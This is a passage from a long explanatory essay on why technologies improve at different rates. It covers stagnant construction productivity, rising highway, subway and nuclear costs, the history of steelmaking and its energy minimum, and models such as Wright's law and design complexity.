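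Goolsbee and Syverson then looked for reasons construction prices might have risen so fast. Material prices had followed general inflation, wages had risen only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than elsewhere, and profit margins had barely changed. So either builders were using more labour and materials per building, which is what falling productivity means, or buildings were improving in ways that the price index missed. Goolsbee and Syverson doubt the second explanation, because better buildings should need costlier materials or more skilled workers. Their argument isn't conclusive, since thicker insulation improves a house without changing the price of insulation.

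Counting houses avoids the price index. Builders of single-family homes completed 2.63 houses per employee per year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. But houses got bigger, from an average of 1,660 square feet in 1973 to 2,480 in 2020. Measured in floor space, productivity in single-family building rose by 0.5% a year after 1990, a quarter of the rate for the whole economy. Productivity in apartment building had no significant trend.

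Measuring construction output by floor space misses improvements in wiring, energy efficiency and finishes. *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction* (Garcia and Molloy, 2025) therefore estimates what the same house, specified down to the kitchen countertops, would have cost to build in different years. The house's cost rose about as fast as the official price index. The paper's most generous allowance for missed quality adds 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would leave construction productivity roughly flat since 1987. Productivity in every other major industry grew by at least 1% a year.

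Productivity grew faster in some parts of the industry. ENR's *Federal economist leads design of a more reliable construction productivity measure* reports that when government researchers built better price indexes for four kinds of construction, they found that productivity had risen in three and stagnated only in highways. Garcia and Molloy also cite a study of 200 building tasks, such as laying a given quantity of bricks, in which output per hour rose by an average of 31% between 1976 and 1998, or 1.2% a year. If single tasks got faster but whole projects didn't, the time saved probably went to waiting, rework and supervision, or to additional tasks.

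### Roads and subways

Federal standards kept the Interstate highways fairly uniform, which makes them good for comparing costs over time. Brooks and Liscow (2021), in *Infrastructure Costs*, found that a new mile cost $8.5 million in 1958–63 and about $24.5 million by the mid-1980s, both in 2016 dollars, a rise of about 4.5% a year. The government expected to spend $192 billion over 13 years on the whole network, but it spent $504 billion over more than 40.

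The increase in cost per mile doesn't seem to come from states building the easy miles first. Adjusting for slopes, water and population density barely changed the result, and states seem to have started where traffic was worst. Wiebe (2025), in *Infrastructure costs*, reran the analysis on the original data and found it robust. Higher prices for labour and materials don't explain the increase either, so each mile must have used more of them. After 1970 states built more elevated sections and more winding routes, and they began putting up noise walls.

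Rising incomes and house prices statistically account for about half of the increase. The link between income and cost was five times as strong after 1970, when new laws, court rulings and protest movements gave residents more influence over projects. Brooks and Liscow suspect that wealthier residents used this influence to demand more expensive roads, but they call their evidence suggestive. Some of the extra money bought benefits that cost per mile doesn't measure, such as quieter neighbourhoods.

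Costs kept rising in later years. Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe (2024), in *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?*, found that the price of a new Interstate lane-mile at least doubled between 1994 and 2008. The data didn't support three common explanations: more building in cities, union labour, and environmentally sensitive sites. They also argue that the Interstate became cheaper by the measure that matters to drivers, because its total cost per mile driven, including the cost of capital, fell by half. But this was largely because interest rates fell.

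For urban rail, cost differences between places are more striking than any trend. The Transit Costs Project's *What the data is telling us* covers 1,020 projects or project phases in 60 countries, which cost an average of $252 million per kilometre in 2025 dollars. An all-tunnel line in Catania, Sicily, cost $61 million per kilometre. Vital City's *Why it costs $4 billion per mile of subway track* puts the cost of the next phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway at more than 11 times the world average.

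The first phase of that line cost roughly 8 to 12 times as much as it would have in a group of cheaper cities, mostly in Italy, Turkey and Sweden. Transit Costs Project breaks the difference into five factors:

| Source of extra cost in New York | Cost multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Oversized stations | 2.06 |
| Custom-built systems and station finishes | 1.35 |
| Labour, mostly overstaffing | 1.5 |
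| Contracting methods | 1.85 |
| Design, planning and management | 1.2 |

No single factor much more than doubles costs, but together they raise costs more than ninefold. One station's excavation was 2.6 times as long as its platform, while in the cheaper cities the excavation was only 3% to 20% longer. Those cities used the same basic technology, sometimes in difficult ground, so New York's costs reflect how it organises the work. Cost trends also differ between places: costs have fallen over time in Italy, while London became unusually expensive between the 1970s and the 1990s.

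### Nuclear plants got more expensive with practice

American nuclear plants became more expensive to build as the industry gained experience. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) examined 107 plants and estimated a learning rate of −115%, meaning that construction cost per unit of capacity rose by a factor of 2.15 with each doubling of total capacity. Planners had typically assumed that costs would fall by 1% to 10% per doubling. The rising construction costs help explain why nuclear electricity got more expensive in Farmer and Lafond's data.

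An average over all nuclear plants could hide improvement within particular designs, so Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the four most common designs separately. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant built was the cheapest.

Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Regulators kept changing the requirements, so companies redesigned and rebuilt parts of plants they were already building. Construction workers told interviewers that they got nothing done for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked materials or tools, or because other crews were in the way.

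The researchers then studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. From 1976 to 1987 its design stayed the same, but workers installed steel 40% more slowly and concrete 50% more slowly. The reactor maker Westinghouse later adopted a design that can cool itself without an operator but needs a steel shell five times as thick. Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30% of the rise in cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety inspections and similar interference, and another 30% to research and design changes. Most of the remaining 40% came from problems on site, such as poor supply of materials and low morale. They assigned causes partly by judgment, and some design changes also served safety, so regulation's full share could exceed 30%.

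### Taller buildings and longer bridges

Productivity and cost may miss what engineers learned to build. Records for height and span capture some of it:

| Record | Period | Change in metres | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallest building | 1908–1931 | 187 → 381 | 3.1% |
| | 1931–1998 | 381 → 452 | 0.3% |
| | 1998–2010 | 452 → 828 | 5.2% |
| | since 2010 | 828 | 0 |
| Longest bridge span | 1883–1937 | 486 → 1,280 | 1.8% |
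| | 1937–2022 | 1,280 → 2,023 | 0.5% |

The height of the tallest building grew by 1.5% a year from 1908 to 2010, and the longest bridge span grew by 1% a year from 1883 to 2022. Neither rate would have been a good guide to the next decade. The building record hardly moved for 67 years after the Empire State Building opened in 1931, then almost doubled in 12 years with the Burj Khalifa. The longest bridge span nearly doubled when the George Washington Bridge opened, also in 1931.

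Records in civil engineering depend on whether someone will pay for them as well as on engineering. Very tall buildings lose floor space to lifts and thick columns, so above a certain height each additional floor costs more than it earns. A long bridge makes sense only where there is wide water to cross and enough traffic. Engineers could probably have built taller buildings and longer bridges sooner if customers had wanted them, just as they could probably have built faster aircraft.

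### Why did builders stop improving?

The most common explanation for construction's poor productivity growth is that every site is different and most structures are one-offs, but this can't fully explain it, because sites were just as varied before 1970, when productivity was rising. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) traces the number of homes started per construction worker back to 1900. It was flat until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970, and then fell sharply. During the rise, it often grew faster than the number of cars per car worker. Developers such as William Levitt built thousands of nearly identical houses on one site, and crews moved from house to house repeating the same task.

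D'Amico and colleagues think that land-use regulation ended this. If large projects are less likely to win approval, developers propose smaller ones. Firms shrink too, because a hundred sites with two houses each are harder to manage than two sites with a hundred. Small firms then have less reason to invest in new methods, because they build fewer houses with them.

Several facts fit this account. The biggest developers of the 1960s worked on parcels of more than 5,000 acres, while the median parcel in a recent sample was seven acres. Firms with fewer than five employees employ two-fifths of workers in single-family building, compared with 2% of workers in manufacturing. Homebuilders with 500 or more employees produce four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. Builders are also smaller and less productive in places with stricter rules. Garcia and Molloy found that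 productivity grew most slowly where permits took longest.

Regulation of this kind might account for the decline in construction productivity, but removing it wouldn't by itself give construction the steady growth of manufacturing. D'Amico and colleagues calculate that homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if their firms were as large as manufacturers', assuming that half of the link between size and productivity is causal. That share is a guess, since builders may grow because they are more productive. After a 40% fall, a 60% gain would only return productivity to about its 1970 level.

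The theory also fits homes better than subways, which governments plan themselves, and construction has lagged in many countries with different planning laws. Added safety and quality improvements that the statistics miss explain part of the rise in costs, but Garcia and Molloy's estimate suggests they explain only some of the productivity gap. Most likely, varied sites and little repetition have always made building hard to improve, and since about 1970 smaller projects and more demands on each one have offset the gains from better tools.

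### Houses from factories

If building sites are the problem, moving the work into factories could help, but several large American attempts to do so did not last. In the late 1940s Lustron made steel houses in a former aircraft factory, with the help of large government loans. It sold about 2,500 before it went bankrupt. In 1969 the federal government launched Operation Breakthrough, which paid companies to develop factory methods for housing, but most of them gave up once the subsidies ended. Katerra, a Californian start-up, raised about $2 billion for a similar effort and went bankrupt in 2021.

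Factories have high fixed costs, and demand for housing is erratic. American housing starts fell by nearly three-quarters between 2005 and 2009. A conventional builder can respond by hiring fewer subcontractors, but a factory owner has to keep paying for the factory. Trucks also limit the size of modules, and workers still have to lay foundations and connect pipes and cables. Westinghouse's newest reactor design used prefabricated steel and concrete modules, but Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the modules didn't raise productivity over earlier years. Workers still had to weld them together, and checking their quality took extra steps.

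Mobile homes are the main success of factory building. They cost roughly half as much per square foot as houses built on site, not counting land, partly because they are simpler. But American factories shipped more than 500,000 a year in the early 1970s and ship only about 100,000 now. Many towns restrict where people can put them, so land-use rules have probably held back factory building as well as large developments.

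### Experience without learning

Under Wright's law, an old industry like homebuilding should improve only slowly, because its cumulative output takes so long to double. Americans build about 1.4 million homes a year and already have nearly 150 million, so the number ever built grows by less than 1% a year. If each doubling cut the cost by 20%, which is close to the rate for rockets, the exponent w would be 0.32, and Sahal's formula would predict that homes get only 0.3% cheaper a year. A changing mix of homes could easily hide such a small improvement.

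Slow growth in output explains slow progress, but it can't explain rising costs. The Interstates were a new programme, and cumulative mileage grew quickly. By Brooks and Liscow's figures, states opened at most 15% of the miles before 1960 and at least 85% by the end of 1979, or at least two and a half doublings. At a 20% learning rate, the cost per mile should have fallen by more than 40%, but it nearly tripled by the mid-1980s. For nuclear plants, the exponent w in Wright's law would have to be about −1.1, and the law doesn't explain why w would be negative.

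Wright's law assumes that builders can use what they learned last time, which is hard when the rules, the design and the firm keep changing. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite evidence that costs fell in France when the same firm built several plants of the same model. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, present China as having kept nuclear costs under control. China approved about ten reactors a year between 2022 and 2025, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power’s Cost Curse*, and its construction costs have declined. Independent checks of Chinese cost data are scarce, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

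## Has steelmaking improved exponentially?

Steelmakers, unlike builders, have kept getting more productive, but mostly in bursts that followed a new process. The price of American steel rails fell by 8% a year between 1871 and 1885, and was about the same in 1908 as in 1885. Between 1960 and 2000, the labour used to make a ton of American steel fell by 3.5% a year. The energy used to make a tonne has fallen by about 1.5% a year since the 1960s, but it can't fall below a minimum set by chemistry.

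### Five changes of process

Iron ore is iron bound to oxygen. In a blast furnace, burning coke (baked coal) takes the oxygen away and leaves molten iron with 4% to 5% carbon. That much carbon makes iron brittle, so steelmakers have to burn most of it out.

Henry Bessemer's converter, patented in 1856, blew air through molten iron. The oxygen burned the carbon in the iron, which gave off enough heat to keep the metal liquid without extra fuel. A batch took about 20 minutes. According to Time, railways used iron rails until about 1870 because steel cost too much to make in quantity. Bessemer's process couldn't remove phosphorus, which makes steel brittle. According to Xconomy's *Milestones of Innovation 17*, the Gilchrist-Thomas version later made it possible to use ores high in phosphorus.

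The open-hearth furnace was slower than the Bessemer process. A flame passed over a shallow pool of metal for most of a working day, which gave workers time to test and correct the steel. They could also melt scrap in the same furnace. Buyers were willing to pay more for open-hearth rails, which cost $2 a ton more than Bessemer rails until 1921, according to the notes to FRED's *Wholesale Price of Steel Rails for Pennsylvania*, a data series on the US Federal Reserve's website.

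Austrian steelmakers introduced the basic oxygen furnace in 1952. It blows pure oxygen instead of air onto the iron, so it wastes no heat on warming nitrogen, and it finishes a batch in well under an hour. America's last open-hearth plant closed in 1991.

In the next step, workers used to pour the steel into separate moulds, let it set, and reheat the blocks before rolling them. In a continuous caster, the steel flows through a cooled mould and comes out as one long strand, which saves much of the reheating and leaves fewer ends to cut off.

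Minimills melt scrap with an electric arc, so they don't need a blast furnace. Minimills and continuous casters began to spread in the United States in 1965, according to Fenton's *Iron and Steel*. At first, minimills made mostly bars and other thick products. In 1989 one began casting slabs about 50 millimetres thick instead of the usual 250. Thinner slabs need much less rolling, which let minimills compete in sheet steel as well.

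### The price of a rail

Taussig's *Tariff History of the United States* gives yearly prices for steel rails, with the American ones converted to gold dollars for the 1870s:

| Year | American price per ton | English price per ton | American output (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | $91.70 | $57.70 | 34,100 |
| 1885 | $28.50 | $23.65 | 963,700 |
| 1893 | $28.00 | $18.50 | 1,130,400 |
| 1898 | $17.60 | $23.50 | 1,977,900 |
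| 1908 | $28.00 | $29.10 | 1,921,500 |

From 1871 to 1898 the American price fell by 81%, or 5.9% a year. Ending in 1898 overstates the lasting decline, because a price war had broken up the producers' cartel the year before. Nearly all of the lasting decline had come by 1885, at 8% a year, or roughly 7% after adjusting for deflation. Extending the 8% rate to 1908 would have given a forecast of about $4 a ton.

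Part of the fall in American rail prices had nothing to do with steelmaking. In 1871 an American railway paid $34 a ton more for rails than an English one, mostly because of a $28 import duty. As American mills multiplied, competition among them removed this premium. The price of English rails, which did not include the premium, fell by only 3.3% a year between 1871 and 1898.

Early steel production grew nearly as fast as chip production later did. FRED's *Steel Ingots and Castings Production for United States* shows total steel output rising from 20,000 tons in 1867 to 533,000 in 1876, a doubling every 1.9 years. For rails, cumulative output since 1871 grew at a log rate of 0.40 a year up to 1885, about two-thirds of the rate for transistors. But each doubling of cumulative output cut the price of rails by only about 14%, against 44% for transistors. In Sahal's formula, most of the difference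 in how fast prices fell therefore comes from w, the exponent relating price to cumulative output, which was four times as large for transistors.

After 1885, cumulative output doubled another 2.7 times by 1908 without lowering the price. Costs may still have been falling, because the price was exactly $28.00 every year from 1902 to 1908, which looks like a price that producers had agreed among themselves. In June 1941 it was $40.

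### Energy, labour and price since 1950

The longest modern series are for energy, where the figures in Smil's IEEE Spectrum essay roughly agree with those of worldsteel's *Energy use in the steel industry*, published by the industry's world association. For labour and price, the best source is Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), in *Reallocation and Technology*, who studied American steel plants:

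| Measure | Period | Change | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per tonne (Smil) | 1950–2010 | about 50 GJ → under 20 GJ | −1.7% |
| Energy per tonne (worldsteel) | 1960s–2024 | about 50 GJ → 20.95 GJ | about −1.5% |
| Labour per ton, US | 1960–2000 | 7.7 hours → 1.8 hours | −3.5% |
| Real price, US | 1982–2000 | halved | −3.8% |
| Output from all inputs together, US | 1963–2002 | +22% | +0.5% |

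(GJ stands for gigajoules, or billions of joules. The labour figures assume that each employee works 2,000 hours a year.)

Smil's rate is slightly high, since a fall from 50 to exactly 20 would be 1.5% a year. The price trend depends heavily on the starting date, because real steel prices rose gradually until about 1980 and the halving came afterwards. Thinner profit margins contributed to the halving. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker estimate that minimills charged 1.8 times the cost of an additional ton in 1963 and 1.1 times in 2002.

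Workers produced about four times as much steel each, yet the industry got only 22% more out of its labour, materials and equipment combined (third and last rows of the table). This is because, as Brooks argued for software, removing part of the work helps only in proportion to the size of that part. Labour made up about 20% of steelmakers' costs, so cutting it by three-quarters saves about 15% of the total and raises overall productivity by about 18%, close to the measured gain. Most of the remaining cost was ore, scrap and fuel, and the industry's use of materials tracked its output closely throughout.

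Even so, steel's overall productivity rose by 28% between 1972 and 2002, compared with 3% for the median manufacturing industry.

### What the minimill contributed

Collard-Wexler and De Loecker studied how much of this gain came from the minimill, using confidential census records for individual plants from 1963 to 2002. They measured each plant's productivity by comparing its output with the output expected from its labour, materials and capital. They adjusted for the prices that plants paid and charged, because integrated mills, which have blast furnaces, sold more expensive products. They also corrected for the closure of failing plants, which then drop out of the records.

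Minimills turned out to be about 7.5% more productive than integrated mills, and slightly more than that when both belonged to the same company in the same year, so better management at the company level doesn't explain the gap. Over the whole period, the industry's 22% gain breaks down roughly as follows:

| Source of the gain | Share |
|---|---|
| Output moving from integrated mills to minimills | 23% |
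| Minimills getting better | 28% |
| Output moving among integrated mills, including openings and closures | 30% |
| Integrated mills getting better | 19% |

A second method puts the minimills' own improvement at 21%. On either estimate, less than a fifth of the gain came from better work inside the older type of mill. Most came from a new type of plant and the closure of weak old ones.

The third row is the one we can least confidently attribute to minimills. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker argue that minimills took over the market for bars and drove out the integrated mills that made them, while integrated mills that made sheet survived. Minimills did make 81% of hot-rolled bars by 2002. But only 78 integrated mills were active in 1963, and after controlling for size and productivity, the link between making sheet and surviving falls just short of the usual level of statistical significance.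 Imports may also have contributed, though Collard-Wexler and De Loecker find that imports could explain at most a third of the industry's gain.

### Stronger steel

All these series count tonnes, but a tonne of steel can do more than it used to. The wire in the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in 1883, could bear about 1,100 megapascals (a unit of force per area) before it broke. The wire in Turkey's 1915 Çanakkale Bridge, which has had the world's longest span since 2022, can bear about 1,960, a gain of 0.4% a year. Car makers have made a larger gain by replacing ordinary sheet that breaks at about 300 megapascals with parts that can bear 1,500 or more.

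Steel deforms when layers of atoms slip past one another, which happens most easily at flaws in the crystal. Metallurgists strengthen steel by hindering this slipping. They refine the grains, add traces of elements such as niobium, or cool the steel so quickly that its atoms lock into a strained arrangement. In the 1950s researchers measured strengths of about 13,000 megapascals in tiny, nearly perfect iron crystals, so the material's limit is several times the strength of the best bridge wire. Engineers run into problems well below that limit, because stronger steel usually stretches less before it cracks and is harder to weld.

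Steel has not become stiffer. Beams of the same dimensions bend by almost the same amount under a given load in every common grade of steel, so a thinner beam of stronger steel sags more. Builders gain little from a stronger grade when sagging or buckling determines a beam's size.

### The minimum that chemistry sets

Fruehan, Fortini and colleagues (2000), in *Theoretical Minimum Energies to Produce Steel for Selected Conditions*, calculated that turning pure ore into a tonne of liquid steel takes at least 8.6 GJ, about as much energy as 300 kilograms of good coal contains. Heating and melting a tonne of pure scrap takes only 1.3 GJ, so the other 7.3 GJ is needed to separate iron from oxygen. Replacing coal with hydrogen would cut emissions, but it wouldn't remove this energy requirement, because making hydrogen also takes energy.

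The blast-furnace route, which makes 72% of the world's steel, used about 24.2 GJ per tonne in 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Iron and steel*. That is 2.8 times the minimum. If energy use fell by 1.7% a year, it would reach the minimum in about 60 years, compared with three years if it halved every two years.

The practical room for improvement is smaller than that, at least with the present process. In the late 1990s, Fruehan and colleagues compared the actual and minimum energy use of each step. Making a tonne of molten iron took 13 to 14 GJ, and the minimum with realistic impurities in the ore and coke was 10.4 GJ, so a perfect blast furnace would have saved only 20% to 26%. At Smil's rate, ironmakers would have reached that minimum by about 2018. *Theoretical Energy Consumption Analysis for Sustainable Practices in Iron and Steel Industry* puts the minimum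 for ironmaking lower, at 8.38 GJ, but under different assumptions.

Steelmakers could save more energy in the steps before and after the furnace. Baking coal into coke and baking powdered ore into lumps used nearly 5 GJ per tonne of steel, and in theory neither step is necessary. Hot rolling used 2.0 to 2.4 GJ per tonne, while the minimum is 0.03 GJ for steel that goes straight from the caster to the rolls. To get most of these savings, steelmakers would need a process that uses raw coal and fine ore directly, which would be another burst of improvement.

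Steelmaking has recently made hardly any progress in energy efficiency. worldsteel's *Sustainability Indicators 2025* (2025) gives energy use of 21.01 GJ per tonne of steel for 2022 and 20.95 for 2024, with carbon dioxide emissions unchanged at 1.92 tonnes per tonne. Besides the physical minimum, low output limits progress, because a half-empty furnace loses nearly as much heat as a full one. Odyssee-Mure's *Energy efficiency trends in steel industry* (2023) found that energy use per tonne had fallen only slightly in the European Union since 2007 and had risen in seven countries, mainly because of the deep recession in the industry.

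The other way to lower the average is to melt more scrap. Electric arc furnaces made 30.3% of the world's 1.85 billion tonnes of steel in 2025, according to Technical Textiles' *Global Recycled Steel Use Rises Despite Lower Steel Production, Reveals BIR Report*. But scrap is steel made from ore years ago, and there isn't enough of it to replace ore while the world's stock of buildings, cars and machines is still growing.

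A forecaster in 1980 could not have predicted from the decline in energy per tonne where it would level off, but a chemist could have calculated the minimum, which is 8.6 GJ for the blast-furnace route. If energy use kept falling at Smil's rate of 1.7% a year from 2023, it would drop below that minimum in the 2080s. The trend has to end before then, and it will probably slow much earlier because the easiest savings have already been made.

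## Why do some technologies improve faster than others?

Chips had several advantages at once. Engineers could improve transistors without redesigning much else, and shrinking transistors made them better in several ways. Production grew very fast, companies hired ever more researchers, and buyers kept finding uses for cheaper chips. Researchers have built a theory of technical progress around each of these advantages. The theories are easier to tell apart in software, rockets, construction and steel, which did not have all these advantages at once.

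### When one change forces others

Suppose an engineer finds a cheaper version of one part of a machine. If the part affects two others, they may have to change too, and the new version is worth having only if all three together cost less than before. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, turned this into a model. A product consists of n components, each with its own cost, and changing any component affects d of them, counting itself. Progress consists of repeated attempts, each with four steps:

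1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than the old sum, and otherwise discard them.

For example, suppose that a new cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that every component's cost has already fallen to 0.1. If d is 1, a new cost is lower than the old one 10% of the time. If d is 2, the two new costs have to add up to less than 0.2, which happens 2% of the time. The chance is 0.45% if d is 3 and about 0.1% if d is 4.

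Each success also makes the next one less likely. When costs halve, the chance of another improvement halves if d is 1, but falls eightfold if d is 3. The typical saving halves as well. The expected saving per attempt is the chance multiplied by the size of the saving, so it is proportional to c^(d+1), where c is the current cost. It follows that after many attempts, t, the cost is proportional to

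t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component, and equals 1 in the example. If attempts rise in proportion to cumulative production, this is Wright's law with w = 1/(γd), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−1/(γd)):

| γd | w | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7% |

The formula can also be used to estimate γd from measured learning rates, which gives about 1.2 for transistors, 2.9 for rocket launches, 3.1 for solar modules and 4.6 for steel rails. The low value for transistors means that either their parts interact less or each part is easier to improve. The learning rate alone doesn't show which, because nobody has an independent measure of γ.

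The number of components, n, does not affect the long-run rate of improvement. A larger n only lengthens a slow period at the start, so having billions of transistors does not slow a chip's long-run improvement if each one affects few others.

Most real designs are uneven, with some parts that affect many others. McNerney and colleagues found that such a product improves only as fast as its slowest component. In one simulated design, one component was much harder to improve than the other six and eventually made up most of the cost. The total cost then stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever an attempt to improve that component succeeded. In another design, four components tied for slowest, and the cost fell smoothly. Uneven designs may therefore be one reason launch costs and steelmaking improved in bursts.

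The model leaves out a good deal. Its engineers try changes at random, whereas real engineers learn from earlier attempts. The pattern of dependence between components never changes, though engineers often make progress by redesigning it. Component costs can approach zero, whereas making steel requires a minimum amount of energy. Costs also never rise, because engineers discard any change that raises them, so the model can't describe the rising costs of American nuclear plants.

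### A test using patents

The model predicts that fields improve more slowly when their parts depend more on one another. Engineers sometimes map which parts of a product affect which others, but Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee found only one such map for a field whose rate of improvement was known. In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017), they used patents instead. Two researchers read 60 patents and listed 30 words that seemed to signal trouble between parts, such as "prevent" and "undesirable". After trying the list on 430 more patents, they kept six words and counted them in the patents of 27 fields.

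Fields whose patents used these words less often improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the count accounts for about a third of the variation. The measure is crude, since even a word that seems relevant can mislead. In one patent on CT scanning, for example, "problem" only meant that the scans were slow. The result supports the direction of the relationship the theory predicts but doesn't test the formula precisely.

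Basnet and Magee also describe the engineer Daniel Whitney's explanation of why chips have so few interactions. Engines and other machines that handle power work efficiently only if each part matches the next, so changing one part affects its neighbours. Chips handle information at very low power, so their designers can deliberately mismatch circuits so that one doesn't disturb another. High power also causes side effects that designers have to suppress, and weight limits push them to use one part for several jobs. Rockets have all of these difficulties. For example, the wall of a rocket's propellant tank usually also carries the load of everything above it.

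### Shrinking and growing

Changing a product's size can improve it even if the rest of the design stays the same. Funk's *Technology Change and the Rise of New Industries* disputes the usual view that cumulative production drives costs down, and points to the dramatic advances in technologies that benefit from becoming smaller, such as chips. Other technologies benefit from becoming larger. Three examples in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) show why making a technology larger usually improves it less than making it smaller.

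A blast furnace's output depends on its volume, while its cost depends mostly on its surface area. Doubling every dimension gives eight times the output for four times the cost, so output per dollar doubles. This agrees with an older finding that doubling a furnace's capacity raised its cost by about 60%. If performance, measured here as output per dollar, is proportional to linear size raised to a power A, then A is about 1 for furnaces.

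For chips, A is about 3, but the gain comes from making transistors smaller. Under Dennard's rules, halving every dimension of a transistor lets a chip of the same size do eight times as much computation. Shrinking the dimensions by 10% gives a 37% gain, whereas making a furnace 10% larger gives a gain of only 10%.

Engines gain even less from being made larger. An engine produces power in proportion to its volume and loses heat in proportion to its surface area, so its power per litre is a − b/s, where s is its length and a and b are constants. If a small engine loses 20% of its power as heat, doubling its length cuts the loss to 10% and raises power per litre by 12.5%. The next doubling raises it by less than 6%, and power per litre can never exceed a.

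Shrinking can also go further than scaling up. The smallest features on chips shrank more than three hundredfold, from about 10 micrometres in the early 1970s to under 30 nanometres. A modern blast furnace is about 30 metres tall, and one three hundred times as tall would be taller than Mount Everest. Larger bridges are harder to build because weight grows with volume and strength only with cross-section, so doubling every dimension doubles the stress from the bridge's own weight. Size hasn't helped rockets carry a larger share of their weight as payload either, since Saturn V did no better than the much smaller Falcon 9.

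Basnet and Magee combine scaling with design complexity in one formula for a field's yearly log rate of improvement:

rate = K × A/d

K is the growth rate of a pool of ideas that every field draws on. In the simulation, ideas combine in pairs to make new ones. If a quarter of the attempted pairings succeed, the pool grows exponentially, at a log rate of 0.118 per time step, and this makes performance improve exponentially too. Combining ideas eventually stops producing new ones, since ten basic ideas allow only 1,023 distinct combinations. Science has to keep supplying new basic ideas, and progress stalled repeatedly in simulations where they arrived too slowly.

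The formula would also explain why faster technologies improve less steadily, a pattern that Farmer and Lafond had no reason to expect. A/d multiplies any irregularity in the supply of ideas as well as the average rate. The formula's explanation of why chips improved so fast is less certain. Chips improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines. Scaling accounts for a factor of about three, so differences in d would have to account for the remaining factor of 2.3, but nobody has measured d for both. Basnet and Magee want scaling exponents for at least ten fields before they consider this part of the formula tested.

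### When output soars

Under Wright's law, two technologies with the same learning rate can improve at very different speeds. The cost falls at a log rate of w × g, where g is the growth rate of cumulative production. Suppose that every technology had a learning rate of 20%, which makes w about 0.32:

| Technology | Log growth rate of cumulative output | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.58 | 17% |
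| American steel rails, 1871–1885 | 0.40 | 12% |
| Solar modules | 0.38 | 11% |
| Rocket launches, at the 2024 pace | 0.06 | 2% |
| American homes | 0.01 | 0.3% |

The gap between 17% and 0.3% comes entirely from how fast output grows. Maturity alone slows an industry's improvement. An industry that has made the same amount every year for 50 years adds only 2% to its cumulative output in the next year, which lowers its cost by about 0.6% at this learning rate.

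The calculation assumes that production causes the fall in cost, and the evidence for that is mixed. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, found 13 technologies that improved significantly before anyone sold them. Researchers improved them by creating new materials, changing processes and making features smaller, so commercial production isn't necessary for progress.

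Wars offer a better test than ordinary markets of whether producing more lowers costs, because governments order more weapons even if prices haven't fallen. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites a study of military production in the Second World War that attributes about half of the fall in costs to accumulated production and half to a trend that would have continued without it. Production may also lower costs indirectly. Lafond and colleagues cite work in which past output mattered because it led a firm to expect more sales, which gave it a reason to spend more on research.

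### More researchers for each doubling

Basnet and Magee's formula gives exponential improvement only if inventors make more attempts as ideas accumulate, as they did in chip making. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that each doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling at a roughly constant pace, so research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, or about 6% a year over 45 years.

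This approach allows a rough estimate of how much transistor density would have grown if the number of researchers had stayed constant. The growth rate is δ × H × A^(−β), where H is the number of researchers, A is here the density already reached, δ is a constant, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. Doubling every two years for 45 years multiplies density about six-million-fold. Research productivity fell 18-fold over that period, which makes β about 0.19. If H had stayed at its starting level, density would have grown only about 1,500-fold, and by the end it would have been doubling every eight years.

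Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity everywhere they looked, but Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, disagree about what it means. They followed the patents of all American firms for 45 years and found that the number of patents per research dollar rose, even after adjusting for quality. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research got about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s it got about 4.8% more. A firm's patents remained just as good a predictor of its productivity growth. The decline in growth came from the part that firms' own patents didn't explain.

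Both findings can be true, because patents vary in how much progress they represent. The figure for chips compares the number of researchers directly with transistor density, so it holds whether or not patents became easier to get. It is also more useful for extrapolating a trend, because it measures how fast research effort had to grow to sustain that trend.

Research effort is less useful for explaining why one field improves faster than another. Benson and Magee found no significant correlation between the number of patents in a field and its rate of improvement, and *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* found that the rate depended little on patent numbers across 1,757 fields. Basnet and Magee suggest that all fields draw on the same growing stock of science and inventions, and that a product's design determines how much of that stock its field can use. Chips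 needed 18 times as many researchers just to keep improving at the same rate, so it would be surprising if a slow field could match them by hiring more researchers.

### Who buys more when prices fall

Companies can keep hiring researchers only if sales grow, and that depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about ε%.

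Elastic demand creates a feedback loop, since lower prices raise output and more output lowers costs. Suppose sales would grow at a rate a if prices stayed the same, so that output grows at a + ε × m when costs fall at a rate m and prices follow. Putting this into m = w × g and solving gives

m = w × a / (1 − w × ε)

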